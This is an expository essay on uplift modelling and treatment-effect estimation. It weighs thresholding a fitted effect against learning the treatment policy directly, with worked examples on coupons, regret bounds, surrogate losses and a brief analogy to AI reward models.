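# Fitting a score and thresholding it versus learning the decision directly, from uplift modelling to AI reward models

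## Two ways to learn whom to treat

Uplift modelling uses data to predict how much an action, such as sending a coupon, will change what a particular kind of customer does. Marketers developed it to choose whom to target with promotions. Statisticians who study medical treatments and social programmes developed much the same methods under the name of heterogeneous treatment effects. Both fields need a rule for deciding whom to treat, and there are two main ways to learn one from data. The first is to estimate the effect of the action on each kind of person, then act wherever the estimate is large enough. The second is to search among possible rules for the one with the best overall results, without first estimating the size of each effect.

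The gains from choosing well can be large. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) describes a field test on 20 million customers of a retailer in May and June 2024. An algorithm allotted coupons for discounts of between 10 and 20 per cent to a random half of them. The retailer's profit on that half was 5.6 per cent higher, apparently in good part because the algorithm changed which customers got which discount.

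### The coupon campaign as a causal problem

Take a simpler campaign with a single coupon. For each customer the firm knows some features x, such as past purchases and the age of the account, and it cares about an outcome Y, the profit it makes on that customer over the next month after paying for the discount. Each customer has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the profit if the firm sends the coupon, and Y(0), the profit if it does not. The difference between them is the effect of the coupon on that customer, and nobody ever observes it. As Zhang, Li and Liu (2021), in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*, explain, only one of the two outcomes ever happens. So the firm settles for an average over customers who look alike:

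τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

This is the treatment effect for people with features x. Statisticians call it the conditional average treatment effect, and marketers call it uplift.

Whom to treat depends on the choice of Y. A coupon can make somebody buy and still lose money. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, warn that the customers whose purchases a promotion raises most may not be the ones on whom it earns the most. If Y is profit, τ(x) is negative for people who would have paid full price anyway. Contact alone can also drive customers away. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, illustrate their methods on simulated data in which a quarter of the customers are "sleeping dogs", people who leave if the firm contacts them and stay otherwise.

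How reliably a comparison of treated and untreated customers estimates τ(x) depends on how the firm chose whom to treat. In a randomised experiment the firm chooses at random, so the difference in average profit between treated and untreated customers with the same x estimates τ(x). Observational data record what the firm happened to do. If it sent coupons to its most loyal customers, they spent more than other customers but would have done so without the coupon too. Statisticians call this confounding. To recover τ(x) from such records, the analyst has to assume that x captures everything that influenced both the sending and the spending. Randomisation makes this true by design, but in an observational study researchers have to defend the assumption by argument or by sensitivity analyses, as Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) explain in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*.

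Both kinds of data also need overlap, which means that for every x that occurs, the probability of getting the coupon must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the firm never sent a coupon to anyone under 25, a model can only extrapolate how customers that young would behave with one. A further assumption is that one customer's coupon does not affect another's behaviour. The same assumption about treatment is plausible enough for radiotherapy but less so for a promotional email, which people can forward to their friends, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

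### The best rule when the effect is known

A policy π assigns to each x a probability π(x) of getting the coupon. Write μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) for the expected profit with and without it, so that τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). The value of the policy is the expected profit when π makes the decisions:

V(π) = E[π(X)μ₁(X) + (1 − π(X))μ₀(X)] = E[π(X)τ(X)] + E[μ₀(X)].

The last term is what the firm would earn if it sent no coupons, and no policy can change it. That leaves E[π(X)τ(X)], which the firm can maximise separately for each kind of customer. Raising π(x) increases the total if τ(x) is positive and reduces it if τ(x) is negative, so π(x) should be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If τ(x) is zero, the choice makes no difference. So if τ is known, no policy beats sending the coupon exactly where τ(x) > 0.

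The cut-off can also be above zero. If each coupon costs c to send and Y doesn't include that cost, the firm should treat customers with τ(x) > c. A doctor may prescribe only if the benefit exceeds a clinically meaningful margin. A firm with fewer coupons than promising customers raises the cut-off until it has enough coupons for everyone above it. In each case, subtracting the cut-off from the effect turns the rule back into a comparison with zero. "Net effect" below means the effect after that subtraction.

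### Estimating the effect

τ is unknown and has to be estimated. The oldest way is the two-model approach, also called the T-learner. The analyst fits one model of profit to the customers who got the coupon and another to those who did not, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Any standard prediction method will work. The weakness is that each model is fitted to predict the level of spending, which may have little to do with the difference the coupon makes. Gutierrez and Gérardy give this as one reason why other methods often beat the two-model approach, because two models can each predict well and still miss the much weaker signal of uplift.

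*Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) simulates 1,000 people with a single feature running from −1 to 1. People above zero were treated with probability 0.9 and people below zero with probability 0.1. The outcome followed the same jagged curve whether or not a person was treated, so the true effect was zero everywhere. The curve fitted to the treated was too smooth below zero, where few people were treated, and the curve fitted to the untreated was too rough above zero, where few were untreated. The estimated effect, which is the difference between the two curves, therefore varied in a complicated way with the feature, purely because of fitting errors.

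Fitting one model to everybody, with the coupon as just another input, has the opposite fault. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) notes that some common algorithms can then ignore the coupon entirely. The same paper found that fitting two separate models, despite its own fault, did especially well when the effect was complicated and the two outcome curves had no trend in common.

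A different idea is to build, for each customer, a number whose average is the treatment effect, and to fit a model to that. Let W be 1 for a customer who got the coupon and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the probability of getting it. The transformed outcome is

Y* = YW/p(x) − Y(1 − W)/(1 − p(x)).

When a fair coin decides who gets the coupon, a customer who got it and brought in 10 has Y* = +20, and one who did not get it and brought in 10 has Y* = −20. Neither figure is a plausible estimate of the coupon's effect on that customer, but the average of Y* among customers with features x is exactly τ(x), provided that x captures all the confounding. Jaskowski and Jaroszewicz introduced a simpler version in 2012 for a yes-or-no outcome and a fair coin. Set Z = 1 for customers who got the coupon and bought, and for those who got no coupon and did not buy, and set Z = 0 for everyone else. Then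 τ(x) = 2P(Z = 1 | x) − 1, and any off-the-shelf classifier can estimate the right-hand side.

The price of the transformed outcome is noise. The DR-learner (for "doubly robust") reduces it by using the two outcome models as a starting point and correcting them. In Kennedy's version the analyst first estimates p, μ₁ and μ₀ on one part of the data. On another part, each customer gets the pseudo-outcome

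φ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + [(W − p̂(x)) / (p̂(x)(1 − p̂(x)))] · (Y − μ̂_W(x)),

where hats mark estimates and μ̂_W is the model for the group the customer was actually in. Suppose the models predict a profit of 12 with the coupon and 10 without, the coin was fair, and the customer got the coupon and brought in 15. The models' own guess at the effect is 2. The customer beat the prediction by 3, which the formula doubles because only half of such customers got the coupon, and φ comes to 8. The last step is a second-stage regression of φ on x, whose result is the estimate of τ. The correction term makes the method forgiving: the bias that survives depends on the product of the errors in p̂ and in the outcome models, so one good component can make up for a mediocre one. Over 500 runs of Kennedy's simulation, regression on a transformed outcome cut the squared bias of the two-model approach about tenfold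 and the doubly robust methods cut it about a hundredfold.

In uplift research, modelling uplift "directly" means altering an algorithm so that it fits the effect itself. For instance, a decision tree can split customers where the estimated uplift differs most between the two branches. This still produces a score for the firm to threshold. In direct policy learning, the analyst instead fixes a class of policies and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This can use the same pseudo-outcomes φ as the two-stage approach. Since φ averages to τ(x), the average of π(xᵢ)φᵢ over customers i estimates the part of V(π) that depends on π. A two-stage analyst regresses φ on x and treats customers whose fitted value is positive, whereas a direct policy learner searches for the rule that gives the largest sum of φ over the customers it treats.

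### What a wrong estimate costs

Let τ̂ be any estimate of τ, and suppose the firm treats exactly where τ̂(x) > 0. Its regret is the value of the best policy overall minus the value of its own. By the formula for V, this equals

E[τ(X) · (1{τ(X) > 0} − 1{τ̂(X) > 0})],

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if not. When τ and τ̂ fall on the same side of zero, the bracket vanishes. When τ is positive and τ̂ is not, the firm forgoes a gain of τ. When τ is negative and τ̂ is positive, the firm suffers a loss of −τ. Either way it loses |τ|, so

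regret = E[|τ(X)| · 1{τ̂(X) has the wrong sign}].

Bonvini, Kennedy and Keele (2023), in *Minimax optimal subgroup identification*, use the same quantity for an arbitrary cut-off θ, replacing |τ(x)| with |τ(x) − θ|. This quantity does not include the size of the estimation error. Overestimating the effect for a customer who belongs above the cut-off anyway adds nothing to it, and a mistake about someone whose net effect is close to zero adds very little.

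For example, suppose the customers fall into four equally large groups. The first row shows the true net effect for each group, which we compare with two estimates.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True net effect | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4 | | |
| Estimate A | 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −2 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Estimate B | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

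By the usual measure of accuracy, B is four times better than A. It is exactly right about the two groups with large effects and off by 1 on each of the others, which is enough to give both the wrong sign. A firm that used B would leave out group 2 and send coupons to group 3, losing 0.5 per customer in each group, or (0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25 per customer overall. The best policy earns 1.375 per customer more than sending no coupons, so the firm would give up about 18 per cent of the available gain. Estimate A is badly wrong about groups 1 and 4 but leads to the correct decision for every group.

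Accuracy still matters, because an estimate can only have the wrong sign at x if its error there is at least |τ(x)|. The regret is therefore never more than the average absolute error, which is never more than the square root of the mean squared error. For B the three figures are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.71. A very accurate estimate therefore leads to good decisions, though an inaccurate one may too. With more data, the regret often shrinks faster than the error.

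Whether A or B is better also depends on the cut-off. If the cost of a coupon rises by 4, only group 1 is worth treating. A firm using A, which puts that group at 3, sends no coupons and forgoes (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 per customer, while a firm using B makes the right decision for every group. The cut-off matters in Kennedy's simulation too. The true effect there is zero everywhere, so when treatment is free, every policy is equally good and the wiggly two-model estimate does no harm. If treatment costs 1, the firm loses 1 on each person whose estimated effect exceeds 1.

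### Easier losses with the same optimum

If the goal is to reduce regret, one can minimise it directly. With pseudo-outcomes, this becomes a weighted classification problem, a reduction that Fernández-Loría and Provost trace to work by Zadrozny in 2003. The method labels each customer "treat" if φᵢ is positive and "do not treat" if it is negative, gives the customer the weight |φᵢ|, and looks for the rule with the smallest total weight of misclassified customers. That rule also has the highest estimated value.

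Learning the decision directly is computationally difficult. Suppose the rule is to treat a customer when some score f(x) is positive. The loss from misclassifying a customer is then a step function of f(x), which jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else. Small adjustments to a model don't change a flat loss, so methods that rely on them can't use it to find improvements, and exact minimisation is intractable for many useful classes of functions. The usual remedy is to replace the loss with a surrogate that is easy to minimise. For customer i, one might use |φᵢ| · log(1 + exp(−sᵢf(xᵢ))), where sᵢ is the sign of φᵢ. This is smooth and convex, so a downhill search over, say, linear scores will not get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

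To lead to the same decisions as the loss it replaces, a surrogate must at least be Fisher consistent. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this for classification with unequal costs. When the surrogate is minimised over the whole population with no restriction on f, every minimiser must have the sign of the optimal decision wherever the two decisions differ in value. The weighted logistic loss above meets this requirement. Among customers with features x, let a be the average of the positive part of φ and b the average size of the negative part, so that τ(x) = a − b. If both are above zero, the minimising score is log(a/b), which is positive exactly when a exceeds b.

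A plausible loss function can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the firm could see the effect of treating each customer, and that among customers with some given features, nine in ten lose it 1 and the tenth gains it 20. The average effect is 1.1, so the firm should treat them all. A model fitted by squared error predicts this average and leads to the right decision. A model fitted by absolute error predicts the median, which is −1, so the firm treats none of them. In *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes*, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan (2020) prove that squared error is Fisher consistent for any distribution. They prove the same for absolute error when the distribution is symmetric about its centre, which this one is not.

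Fisher consistency concerns exact minimisers, and no real procedure reaches one. Calibration covers the near misses. (Forecasters use the word for predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies, which is a different idea.) In the form that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) gave it in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, there is a non-decreasing function ψ, with ψ(0) = 0, such that

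ψ(regret) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function could achieve. If ψ is positive for every positive regret, driving the excess to zero drives the regret to zero, and the shape of ψ gives the rate of exchange. Squared error on the treatment effect is an example. Its excess is the mean squared error of τ̂, and the bound from the four-group example amounts to ψ(r) = r². So fitting a score and thresholding it is itself a surrogate method, with squared error as the surrogate. In cost-sensitive classification the two properties stand or fall together: Song and colleagues restate the known result that ψ is invertible exactly when the loss is Fisher consistent.

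These guarantees compare the fitted function with the best of all functions, whereas a firm searches a limited class, such as linear scores or shallow decision trees. The class is misspecified if it does not contain the true function or, in a search among policies, the best policy. A class can contain one without the other. In *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) draw a curved treatment effect that no straight line can match, though a line that crosses zero at the right point makes every decision correctly. The line with the smallest squared error crosses zero elsewhere. Under misspecification, then, the best member of the class depends on whether members are ranked by accuracy or by payoff.

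### The same shape in AI training, and three positions

Developers of AI systems face a problem of the same form, with the prompt in place of the customer's features and the response in place of the coupon. Most commonly, they first fit a reward model, which scores each response, to human or AI judgements of which responses are better, and then train the system to produce responses that score highly. Other methods fit the system to the judgements without a separate score. One difference from the coupon campaign is that training changes which responses the system produces, so the system can begin to produce responses unlike any that the judges saw, where overlap fails.

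People who favour fitting the effect and then thresholding it rely on the bound above, by which a good enough score yields good decisions at any cut-off the firm later adopts. Frauen and colleagues add that a doctor can compare an estimated effect with medical knowledge and weigh it against side effects, which a recommendation alone does not allow. This approach assumes that the model can estimate the effect accurately near the cut-off.

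Fernández-Loría and Provost argue instead that one should optimise the assignment of treatments directly where possible. They reason that data are limited and models are restricted, so accuracy is wasted on customers whose treatment was never in doubt. This approach requires estimating the value of each policy well enough to distinguish the best from those that look good by chance, and solving the hard search problem, at least approximately.

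A third approach still targets the decision but replaces the step-shaped loss with a convex surrogate. This requires only as much computation as an ordinary regression, but it can deliver the full benefit of direct policy learning only if the class of scores is rich enough for the two losses to have the same optimum.

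## The case for fitting the effect and then thresholding it

Supporters of the plug-in method treat the choice of whom to treat as a prediction problem. A firm that knows how much a coupon changes its profit from each customer also knows who should get one, and regression is a well-understood way to estimate that change that needs little computation. Theorems show that, under conditions that often hold, the loss from bad decisions shrinks much faster than the error in the estimates, and sometimes faster than it would if the firm had optimised the decision directly. Supporters cite these results against the usual objection that regression minimises the wrong loss, since the firm earns money from its decisions rather than from the accuracy of its estimates.

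### From estimation error to regret

The argument starts from a bound in the previous section. Since an estimate can have the wrong sign only where its error is at least |τ(x)|,

regret ≤ E|τ̂(X) − τ(X)|.

An estimate that converges to the true effect therefore eventually leads to the best policy overall, but the bound can shrink slowly. Suppose the data cover n customers and the analyst knows only that the effect is a smooth function of d features, with roughly β derivatives. The average error then shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)). With two derivatives and ten features, this is n^(−1/7), so the firm needs 128 times as many customers to halve the bound. A direct search for the best rule can achieve n^(−1/2) if the boundary between the people to treat and the people to leave alone is simple enough, in which case halving the bound takes only four times as many customers.

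Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, report that researchers often took this comparison as an argument against plug-in rules. They call it "not quite legitimate", because one rate requires a smooth function and the other a simple boundary, and neither condition implies the other. They study classification, where the score is the probability that an item belongs to a class and the cut-off is one half. The same reasoning applies to treatment effects, with τ(x) replacing the distance between that probability and one half.

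### When few people are near the cut-off

The bound above is loose because it charges for errors about everybody, including customers whose treatment is not in doubt. How much can be saved depends on how many people have effects close to zero. The margin condition puts a limit on this number:

P(0 < |τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0,

where C and α are constants. With α = 0 the condition rules nothing out. If effects are spread out over the customers without piling up near zero, the share of people within t of zero is roughly proportional to t, and α = 1. If there is a gap around zero that contains nobody, the condition holds for every α, however large. People whose effect is exactly zero do not count, since no decision about them can be wrong.

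Suppose the estimate is never off by more than δ. Mistakes can then occur only where |τ(x)| is at most δ. Each mistake costs at most δ, and at most a share C·δ^α of the customers are close enough to zero for one to happen. Multiplying the two gives

regret ≤ C·δ^(1+α).

For example, suppose the effects are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that C = 1 and α = 1. If the errors are at most 0.1, only the 10 per cent of customers with effects within 0.1 of zero can get the wrong decision. The regret is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the first bound. Halving the maximum error cuts this bound to a quarter.

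Real estimates come with no guaranteed maximum error. Audibert and Tsybakov handle this by sorting people into bands by distance from the cut-off, each reaching twice as far out as the one before. A wrong decision in an outer band adds more regret, but it also requires a larger estimation error. For many regression methods, the probability of an error larger than t at a given x falls at least as fast as exp(−a·t²), up to constants, where a grows with the amount of data. This probability falls fast enough to outweigh the extra regret per wrong decision, so the people nearest the cut-off determine the regret, which is of order a^(−(1+α)/2). For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, a is proportional to n, so the regret shrinks like n^(−(1+α)/2), or 1/n when α = 1.

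Audibert and Tsybakov used this argument to disprove two conjectures: that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than classifiers chosen by their error count, and that no classifier could converge faster than 1/n. In their view, the comparison depends mainly on whether it is more natural to make assumptions about the function or about the boundary, and they did not conclude that plug-in methods are better in general.

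Two things limit how much the margin condition can help a firm. First, α is seldom large. Bonvini and colleagues point out that a smooth effect that changes sign where there are many people must pass through small values, which keeps α at 1 or below. So for most campaigns, the regret can be expected to shrink like the square of the error and no faster. Second, the constant C can be large. If the effects are spread between −0.01 and 0.01, C is 100, and an estimate with errors of 0.05 gets no help from the condition. The condition helps only when the errors are smaller than a typical effect, which can take a lot of data when promotions have little influence on anyone.

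### A worked comparison of the two methods

A fair test of whether the plug-in method can beat direct optimisation has to give both methods the same models. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) does this, first in an example simple enough to solve by hand.

A single feature X is spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The decision z is either +1 or −1, and its loss is z·Y, where Y equals X plus normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². Y averages x among people with X = x, so the decision with the lower expected loss is −1 when x is positive and +1 when x is negative. The analyst knows that the average of Y given X = x is a straight line in x with slope 1, but not where it crosses zero. The candidate models are therefore f_θ(x) = x − θ, and the rule for θ chooses +1 when x is at most θ and −1 when x is above it. The true value is θ = 0.

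If θ is positive, the rule makes the wrong decision for everyone between 0 and θ. Each of these mistakes costs 2x, because the decision is +1 where it should have been −1. As the density of X is ½,

regret = ∫₀^θ 2x · ½ dx = θ²/2,

and by symmetry the same holds for negative θ. (For a coupon the decisions are 1 and 0, a mistake costs |x|, and the regret is θ²/4. The comparison below is unaffected.)

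The plug-in method fits θ by least squares. The estimate is the average of the Xᵢ minus the average of the Yᵢ, which equals the average noise with its sign reversed. It has mean zero and variance σ²/n, so the expected regret is σ²/(2n), or 0.005 with σ² = 1 and 100 people.

The direct method chooses the θ whose rule would have cost least on the same data. Its expected regret is harder to calculate, so Hu and colleagues simulated it, with σ² = 1 and 500 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a log-log plot of regret against sample size, the slope was −1.02 for the plug-in method and −0.669 for the direct method, which means regret shrank roughly like 1/n for the first and n^(−2/3) for the second. At those rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes ten times as much data with the plug-in method and about 32 times as much with the direct method.

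The direct method is slower because it ignores most of what the data show about θ. Suppose it is choosing between a cut-off at 0 and a cut-off at some small θ. The two rules differ only for people between the cut-offs, so only those people, about nθ/2 of them, affect the comparison. The true difference in regret is of order θ², while the noise in the estimated difference is of order √(θ/n). The difference exceeds the noise only when θ is larger than about n^(−1/3), and an error of that size in θ means a regret of about n^(−2/3). Least squares uses everyone's data, and a person at x = 0.9 is as informative about θ as a person at x = 0.01, because in the model the height of the whole line depends on where it crosses zero. The direct method uses the models only to generate cut-offs and ignores what they imply about the size of the effect everywhere else.

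The difference remains even without noise. Least squares then finds θ exactly and has zero regret. The direct method cannot distinguish between thresholds that fall between the same two neighbouring observations, because they all have the same estimated loss, so its regret falls only like 1/n².

Hu and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for decisions whose loss is linear in an unknown quantity, including the choice of whom to treat. They assume that the class of models contains the truth and is not too complex. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed rates for a parametric model are as follows.

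| Margin condition | Plug-in | Direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (no restriction) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| α = 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) |
| α = 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) |
| Nobody near the cut-off | faster than any power of n | n^(−1) |

The last entry for direct optimisation agrees with earlier policy-learning results that *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) cites. In those results, direct methods reach a rate of 1/n if effects stay away from zero and the best policy is in the policy class.

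A better search would not close the gap, because Hu and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a faster rate than the one in the right-hand column if the analyst knows only that the class of policies contains the best one. The plug-in method is faster because it also assumes that the class of models contains the effect itself, not just a function with the same sign.

The one-parameter example is as favourable to least squares as an example can be, and it is meant only as an illustration. A harder experiment in the same paper involved finding the cheapest route across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges, where the cost of each edge depends on five features through a fifth-degree polynomial. Exact direct optimisation was not feasible, so the direct method used a convex surrogate. When both methods had the right polynomial terms, the plug-in method had the lower regret. When both had a flexible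 kernel model, which could only approximate the truth, the plug-in method did almost as well as with the right terms, and the surrogate method did worse. With a straight-line model, which was badly wrong, the surrogate method did better. The kernel result matters most in practice, because few analysts know the right terms in advance. It is not a clean test of direct optimisation, though, because the method used a surrogate and its kernel version had to be fitted approximately for samples above 500, which may explain some of its extra regret.

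### Decisions that are a matter of degree

A shop deciding how much stock to order faces a smoother problem than a firm deciding who gets a coupon, since a slightly wrong order costs only slightly more than the best one. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of making such decisions. Estimate-then-optimise, the plug-in method, fits a model of demand by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It then computes the best order as if the model were true. The integrated method uses the same model but picks the parameters whose recommended orders would have cost least on past data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the order that would have cost least on that data.

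If the model is well specified, the regret of all three methods shrinks like 1/n, so the rate does not distinguish them as it did in the previous example. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore multiply the regret by n and compare its large-sample distributions. Estimate-then-optimise is best, followed by the integrated method and then sample average approximation. This ranking holds in the sense of stochastic dominance: for any amount r, the scaled regret is no more likely to exceed r under estimate-then-optimise than under the other two. A firm that cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average would therefore rank the methods the same way.

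This is because, near the optimum, regret is approximately quadratic in the parameter error, and by the Cramér–Rao bound no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than maximum likelihood. Choosing the parameters by how well their decisions would have done on past data can therefore only add noise. The advantage can be small, since the theorem allows ties. If the model is misspecified, the advantage disappears and the order of the three methods reverses. The regret of estimate-then-optimise then settles at a level at least as high as that of the integrated method, while the regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero.

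### Thresholding an estimated treatment effect

In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, the data include the outcome of either decision in every past case. But a firm that sends coupons sees each customer's profit only with the coupon or only without it, so it has to estimate the effect from pseudo-outcomes like those in the previous section. Bonvini and colleagues show that the argument still holds in this setting. For any estimate of the treatment effect and any cut-off, the regret is of the order of the estimate's largest error raised to the power 1 + α, where α now describes how few people have effects near that cut-off.

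They also show that, under suitable conditions, the rate depends only on how accurate the estimate is near the cut-off. Elsewhere the estimate can converge extremely slowly, as long as it converges. If the coupon's effect is smooth among customers who barely gain from it, wild variation among those who gain a lot does little harm.

The regret bound for the DR-learner, the doubly robust method described earlier, has two parts. The first is the regret the analyst would face if the true pseudo-outcomes were known. With a local polynomial fit, it shrinks like n^(−(1+α)β/(2β+d)), where β is the smoothness of the effect near the cut-off and d is the number of features. With two derivatives, four features and α = 1, the error in the estimated effect shrinks like n^(−1/4) and this part of the regret like n^(−1/2). The second part comes from the bias left by estimating the pseudo-outcomes.

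Bonvini and colleagues then threshold a more elaborate estimator, the Lp-R-learner, and prove that under their smoothness assumptions no method, even one that never estimates an effect, can make worst-case regret shrink at a faster rate. This is consistent with the faster rates of direct policy learning, which assume instead that the best rule belongs to a simple class. If the analyst knows only that the effect is smooth, optimising the decision directly cannot improve on the rate achieved by thresholding the estimate.

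Results about rates are of little help with a single close call, such as a group of customers for whom the estimated effect is barely positive. Hirano and Porter (2006), in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2009, study this case by letting the true effect shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, so that its sign never becomes obvious. In the limit, the problem becomes deciding whether the mean of a normal distribution is above zero after seeing one draw from it, with a known standard deviation equal to the standard error of the estimate. The rule that minimizes the largest possible regret is to treat if the draw is positive. So if an estimate makes full use of the data, no rule has a smaller maximum regret in large samples than treating whenever the estimate is above zero.

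This rule treats on any positive estimate, whereas common practice is to treat only if the effect is statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is b standard errors above zero. The rule then wrongly withholds treatment with probability Φ(−b), where Φ is the normal distribution function, so the expected regret is b·Φ(−b) standard errors. This is largest when b is about 0.75, where it is 0.17. Under a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the estimate has to exceed 1.645 standard errors, and the largest regret is about 0.84, nearly five times as much. The test makes harmful treatment rare, but it often withholds treatment from people who would benefit. Hirano and Porter also find the best cut-off when each kind of mistake carries a fixed loss, whatever the size of the effect. By their formula, the 5 per cent test is the right rule if treating wrongly is 19 times as bad as wrongly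 withholding treatment. A doctor may have reason to weigh the mistakes this way for a dangerous drug, but a firm sending out coupons seldom does.

The result holds separately for each x and requires an estimate of the effect whose error is of order 1/√n. It covers parametric models, as well as sorting customers into a fixed number of groups and giving each group whichever option had the higher average outcome. It does not cover flexible estimates over continuous features, which converge more slowly and to which the theorems of Bonvini and colleagues apply.

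### Inspecting and reusing the estimate

Apart from regret, another reason to fit an effect is that people can check the estimate. Hu and colleagues observe that quantitative tools more often support a decision-maker than replace one. If a model predicts a gain of 40 from sending a coupon to a customer who has never spent more than 10, a manager can tell that something is wrong with the model. If the model only recommended sending the coupon, the manager would have no reason to suspect a problem.

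The analyst can also take account of uncertainty in the estimate. If a band around τ̂ contains the whole true curve with 95 per cent probability, Bonvini and colleagues show how to use it to define two groups of customers. The first contains those whose entire band is above the cut-off, and the second contains those for whom at least part of the band is. With 95 per cent probability, everybody in the first group has a true effect above the cut-off and nobody outside the second group does. The firm can send coupons to the first group at once and run a further experiment on the customers who are only in the second.

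An estimate of τ can also be reused. If the cost of a coupon or the size of the budget changes, the firm only has to move its cut-off. A policy learned directly for the old cost specifies only who should get a coupon at that cost, so the firm would have to learn a new one from the data. Reusing the estimate works only if it is also accurate near the new cut-off, and an analyst who tuned the model to a single campaign may never have checked that.

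Fitting also avoids the hard search that direct optimisation requires. The plug-in method works with any regression technique, including boosting and other methods that do not search a fixed class of functions, and the software is fast. The DR-learner's last step can also use fewer features than the earlier ones, so a hospital can adjust for everything that influenced its doctors' past choices and still estimate an effect that depends only on age and blood pressure.

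### The assumption behind the fast rates

The results in favour of the plug-in method all assume that the fitted model can represent the true effect or, if the model is flexible, that the effect is smooth enough to estimate closely from the available data. Hu and colleagues accept that when this assumption fails, the plug-in method may miss even the best policy in the allowed class, while direct optimisation still approaches that policy as the data grow. They suggest that this may be the main reason to prefer direct optimisation.

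No model is exactly right, and how much error estimate-then-optimise can tolerate depends on the amount of data. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows this for smooth decisions such as stock orders by comparing the model's error with the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. Estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret of the three methods that Elmachtoub and colleagues studied when the model's error is much smaller than the sampling error, and generally the highest when it is much larger. When the two errors are about equal, it has the least variance and the most bias, and any of the three methods may have the lowest regret. Sampling error shrinks with more data but a fixed model's error does not, so a demand model that is good enough for a shop with a hundred days of sales records may be too crude for a chain with a million.

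## The case for optimising the decision itself

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995), Vladimir Vapnik advised people with limited data to solve their problem directly rather than solve a more general one first. Supporters of direct policy learning apply this advice to treatment decisions. A firm sending coupons only needs to know whether a coupon's effect on each customer is positive, not how large it is. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that grouping customers by effect size is a more general task than grouping them by how the firm should treat them, and that a method built for the narrower task can make better use of the same data.

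Uplift researchers make a similar complaint about the two-model approach, that it fits spending rather than the difference the coupon makes. Fitting the difference itself removes that mismatch, but the model can still fit variation that doesn't change the decision. A small decision tree that splits customers where the estimated effect varies most may use up its splits separating customers with an effect of 10 from those with an effect of 50, although all of them should get the coupon.

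Vapnik's advice fails in the previous section's one-feature example, where customers far from the cut-off helped to locate it because the analyst knew the shape of the effect. If the assumed shape is wrong, those customers can shift the estimated cut-off away from the best one.

### Estimating what a policy would earn

Direct policy learning requires an estimate of V(π) for policies that the firm has never used. The simplest estimate uses the customers for whom the firm happened to do what π recommends:

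V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Wᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / P(Wᵢ = π(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ).

This is inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability p(x) of getting the coupon. If a customer had a one-in-four chance of getting a coupon and got one, and π would also send them one, that customer counts four times, to make up for three similar customers who did not get one. If the firm knows the probabilities and none of them is zero, the estimate is right on average for any policy fixed in advance, without any model of profit.

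Only the term E[π(X)τ(X)] in a policy's value depends on π, so it is enough to give each customer a score that averages to τ(x). *Efficient Policy Learning from Surrogate-Loss Classification Reductions* (Bennett and Kallus, 2020) describes the three commonly used scores.

| Score | Formula | Averages to τ(x) if |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | the transformed outcome Y* | the probabilities are right |
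| Outcome-model | μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) | the difference between the models is right |
| Doubly robust | the pseudo-outcome φ | the probabilities or the outcome models are right |

The analyst then chooses a class of policies and finds the one whose treated customers have the largest total score. Suppose there are six customers, and each policy in the class sends a coupon to everyone whose last purchase was at least c months ago, for a different value of c.

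| Months since last purchase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −6 | 4 | −5 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Total if c is this month | 3 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 7 | −1 |

The best rule has c = 4 and an estimated gain of 10/6, or about 1.7, per customer over sending no coupons. It sends a coupon to the last customer despite a negative score and not to the second despite a positive one, because no rule in the class can do otherwise.

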